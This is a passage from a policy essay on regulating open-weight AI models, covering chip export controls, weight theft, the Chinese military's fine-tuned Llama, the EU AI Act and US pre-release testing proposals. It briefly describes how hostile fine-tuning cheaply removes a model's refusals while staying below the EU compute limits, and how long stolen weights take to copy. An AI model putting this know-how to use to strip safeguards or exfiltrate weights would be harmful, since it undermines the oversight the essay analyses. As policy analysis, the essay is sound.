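Amodei's preferred remedy is to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He argues that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States does.

A rough formula shows how chips and distillation work together. Suppose the leading American developer has R times as much effective computing power as its Chinese rival, where "effective" allows for how well each uses its chips, and suppose the frontier's effective computing power grows by a factor of g each year. The lag in months is then about

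12 × log(R) / log(g)

With made-up values of 5 for R and 10 for g, the lag is 8.4 months. If distillation makes the rival's computing three times as productive, R falls to 1.67 and the lag to 2.7 months. If tighter chip controls then halved the rival's computing power, the lag would rise to 6.3 months. The formula stops working when R gets close to 1, because a rival that has caught up no longer has a leader to copy.

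So controls could give defenders several more months to repair software, even against a rival that distils, but they can't affect a model that people have already downloaded. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips, as the White House official alleged, the controls are poorly enforced, and there is reason to expect much from better enforcement. If it didn't, a Chinese company came close to the frontier without those chips, which gives no such reason.

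Chip controls fit Amodei's main concern better than the other measures under discussion, because they also hinder a government that trains models in secret and never publishes them. Chip sellers have an obvious interest in opposing the controls, and American laboratories that compete with Moonshot have an obvious interest in supporting them.

### Stolen weights and the Chinese army's Llama

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that closing American models would not keep them from China. He wrote that adversaries are good at espionage and that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". If models were closed, he argued, a few large companies and hostile states would have the best AI, while start-ups and universities would not.

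Models have grown since then, but Apple's compressed version of Muse Spark Open, at 493 gigabytes, still fits on a large thumb drive. A thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the full 1,632 gigabytes in under four hours. A company can make this harder by capping how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. With a cap of 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take 15 days, which gives the security team a much better chance of noticing.

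Zuckerberg may well be right that the best spies could steal a model's weights. A 2024 study by the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to attack them and concluded that keeping out the most capable states would take far more investment over several years. But a stolen model will be out of date within months, so a thief has to keep stealing new ones, while a developer that publishes its weights gives each new model away. The risk of theft is a reason for stronger security, which Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes to make compulsory for frontier developers.

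The best-known case of Chinese military interest in an American open model was a modest one. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had built ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence, by fine-tuning an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and Meta replied that the model was old and the use unauthorised.

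The researchers used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, so ChatBIT was probably not much of an advance. The case still shows that a licence can't keep a foreign army from using a model. But it is weak evidence about the effect of publishing a model today, because the Chinese army can now download stronger models from Chinese companies or ask those companies for help.

### Watching and waiting

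The American government considered restricting open weights once before. In July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restrictions for now. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence on the risks, and be ready to act if the risks grew. OpenAI had submitted its account of state hackers to this inquiry.

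Monitoring open models was good advice when the best of them could do little harm, but monitoring usually starts after a model is public. The government learned a lot about GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from CAISI's tests, but because both models were already public, it could only use the results to prepare defences or to decide about later releases. A monitoring policy therefore needs a trigger agreed in advance, such as a level of hacking ability above which developers must show their models to somebody before publishing them.

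Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis expects open models to have today's dangerous hacking abilities, and perhaps much more serious biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months. If GLM-5.3 is as good as Anthropic's researchers found, open models took only about six weeks to gain the hacking abilities.

### Europe's partial exemption

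The European Union's AI Act is the main law that already treats open models differently. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Developers of open-source models are exempt if they publish the weights, the design and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

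The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. Whether or not they publish the weights, developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights against theft, although securing them serves little purpose once anyone can download them.

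The Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude licences that restrict commercial use or limit the number of users from the open-source exemption, so Muse Spark Open probably wouldn't qualify even if it posed no systemic risk. Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence is the kind the exemption is meant to cover.

Training compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Developers estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying six by the number of weights active for each token and the number of training tokens. This gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 outperformed the Llama model on many tests, yet it falls well below the limit. Europe can designate such a model individually, but a rule without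 that power would miss it.

The Act also lets the Commission order a company to withdraw or recall a model, which would achieve little once the weights are public.

### What the United States requires now

Federal law doesn't require developers to have models tested before release. The closest thing is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, says the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

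The review concentrates on hacking. The National Security Agency sets the threshold on a classified benchmark, so a developer can't tell for itself whether its model meets it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House finished the detailed framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not published it by September. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a de facto licensing system.

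Conner's description has some merit. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the US government intervened twice in the summer of 2026 to restrict or delay frontier models, so a company might hesitate to decline a voluntary review. Not knowing whether officials will object after a launch is worse for open-weight developers, because they can't withdraw a model once it is released.

The framework covers American models, but the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI can test those only once it has access to them, which is usually after release.

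Some states have gone further. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* names laws in California, New York and Illinois. The administration wants Congress to override burdensome state laws, but its proposal of March 2026 has not become law, according to CPO Magazine.

### Who would test, and which models

Several heads of frontier laboratories want stronger rules. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Laboratories would share their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable and become binding, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

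Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer tests the model, at least one independent evaluator reviews the work, and the government can block a dangerous model. OpenAI wants CAISI to run mandatory tests itself, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

| Rule or proposal | Who tests | Which models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
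| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Above a secret hacking threshold | None on paper |
| Frontier AI Standards Body (Google DeepMind's chief) | The new body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Above set scores on benchmarks | None at first, later a bar on US deployment |
| Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic's proposal) | The developer, with an outside evaluator | Over 10²⁵ operations, from a large company | Government can block |
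| EU AI Act | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | Presumed over 10²⁵ operations, plus any the Commission names | Commission can order withdrawal |

The thresholds would cover different companies. Anthropic's proposal applies only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in spending on AI research and development. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so it would be exempt unless it has grown very quickly or spends a great deal on research, even though Anthropic's own researchers published the warning about that model. An exemption would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's call in July to test "all sufficiently capable models". Hassabis's benchmarks would cover GLM-5.3 whatever its developer's size. They are the better choice, provided the body updates them often and keeps some questions secret so that developers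 can't train on them.

A national rule has much less power over a foreign developer. If Kimi failed the test, the United States could ban American companies from using it, but Amodei considers such a ban useless against criminals. Moonshot might care about losing paying American customers, but Airbnb and DoorDash pay nothing to the Chinese companies whose models they run. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and hopes Beijing would agree to limited cooperation because AI-made biological weapons threaten China too. Until it does, mandatory tests would hold back American open-weight developers more than Chinese ones.

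That objection isn't decisive. A test could compare an American model with the best one already available for download and allow its release if it added nothing dangerous, while also checking the total increase in danger against a fixed baseline. American developers could then keep pace with Moonshot without being the first to release a more dangerous model.

### Fine-tuned versions

Hugging Face hosts huge numbers of modified models, and nobody could test them all. The European guidelines treat a company as the developer of a new model only if its changes take more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. California's law counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

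The European rule spares small companies, but it can miss dangerous changes. Fine-tuning Muse Spark Open on 305 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack on filtered models, would take about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations. The rule's limit, a third of 10²⁵, is more than 40,000 times as much. An attacker can therefore remove a model's refusals while staying far below the limit, and wouldn't report it anyway.

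It makes more sense for the original developer to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and submit the result for testing. If that version passes, the start-ups that adapt the model for customer letters don't need tests of their own. But a company that does a lot of further training on someone else's weights should need its own test if its version crosses a capability threshold.

### What testing would cost a small developer

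Automated tests are cheap. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5, so ten attempts at each of the institute's 70 short hacking tasks would cost under $9,000. Hostile fine-tuning can cost a million dollars or more, and laboratory trials with hundreds of people would add to that.

If a full assessment cost $3 million, to use an invented figure, a company that spends $1 billion a year on research could easily afford it, but it would ruin a start-up with $10 million. Axios makes the same point about lawyers and security staff, whom the large laboratories already employ. Delay also costs money. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published its weights, and a 30-day wait would have made that 94.

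Both Anthropic and Hassabis would exempt most start-ups. Small companies with very capable models are harder to handle, and they could become common as training gets cheaper. Anthropic's thresholds would let such a company release its model untested, while the cost of testing under Hassabis's proposal might bankrupt it. The simplest answer is to require testing based on a model's capabilities and set each company's share of the cost by its finances, since Hassabis already wants industry to fund the standards body.
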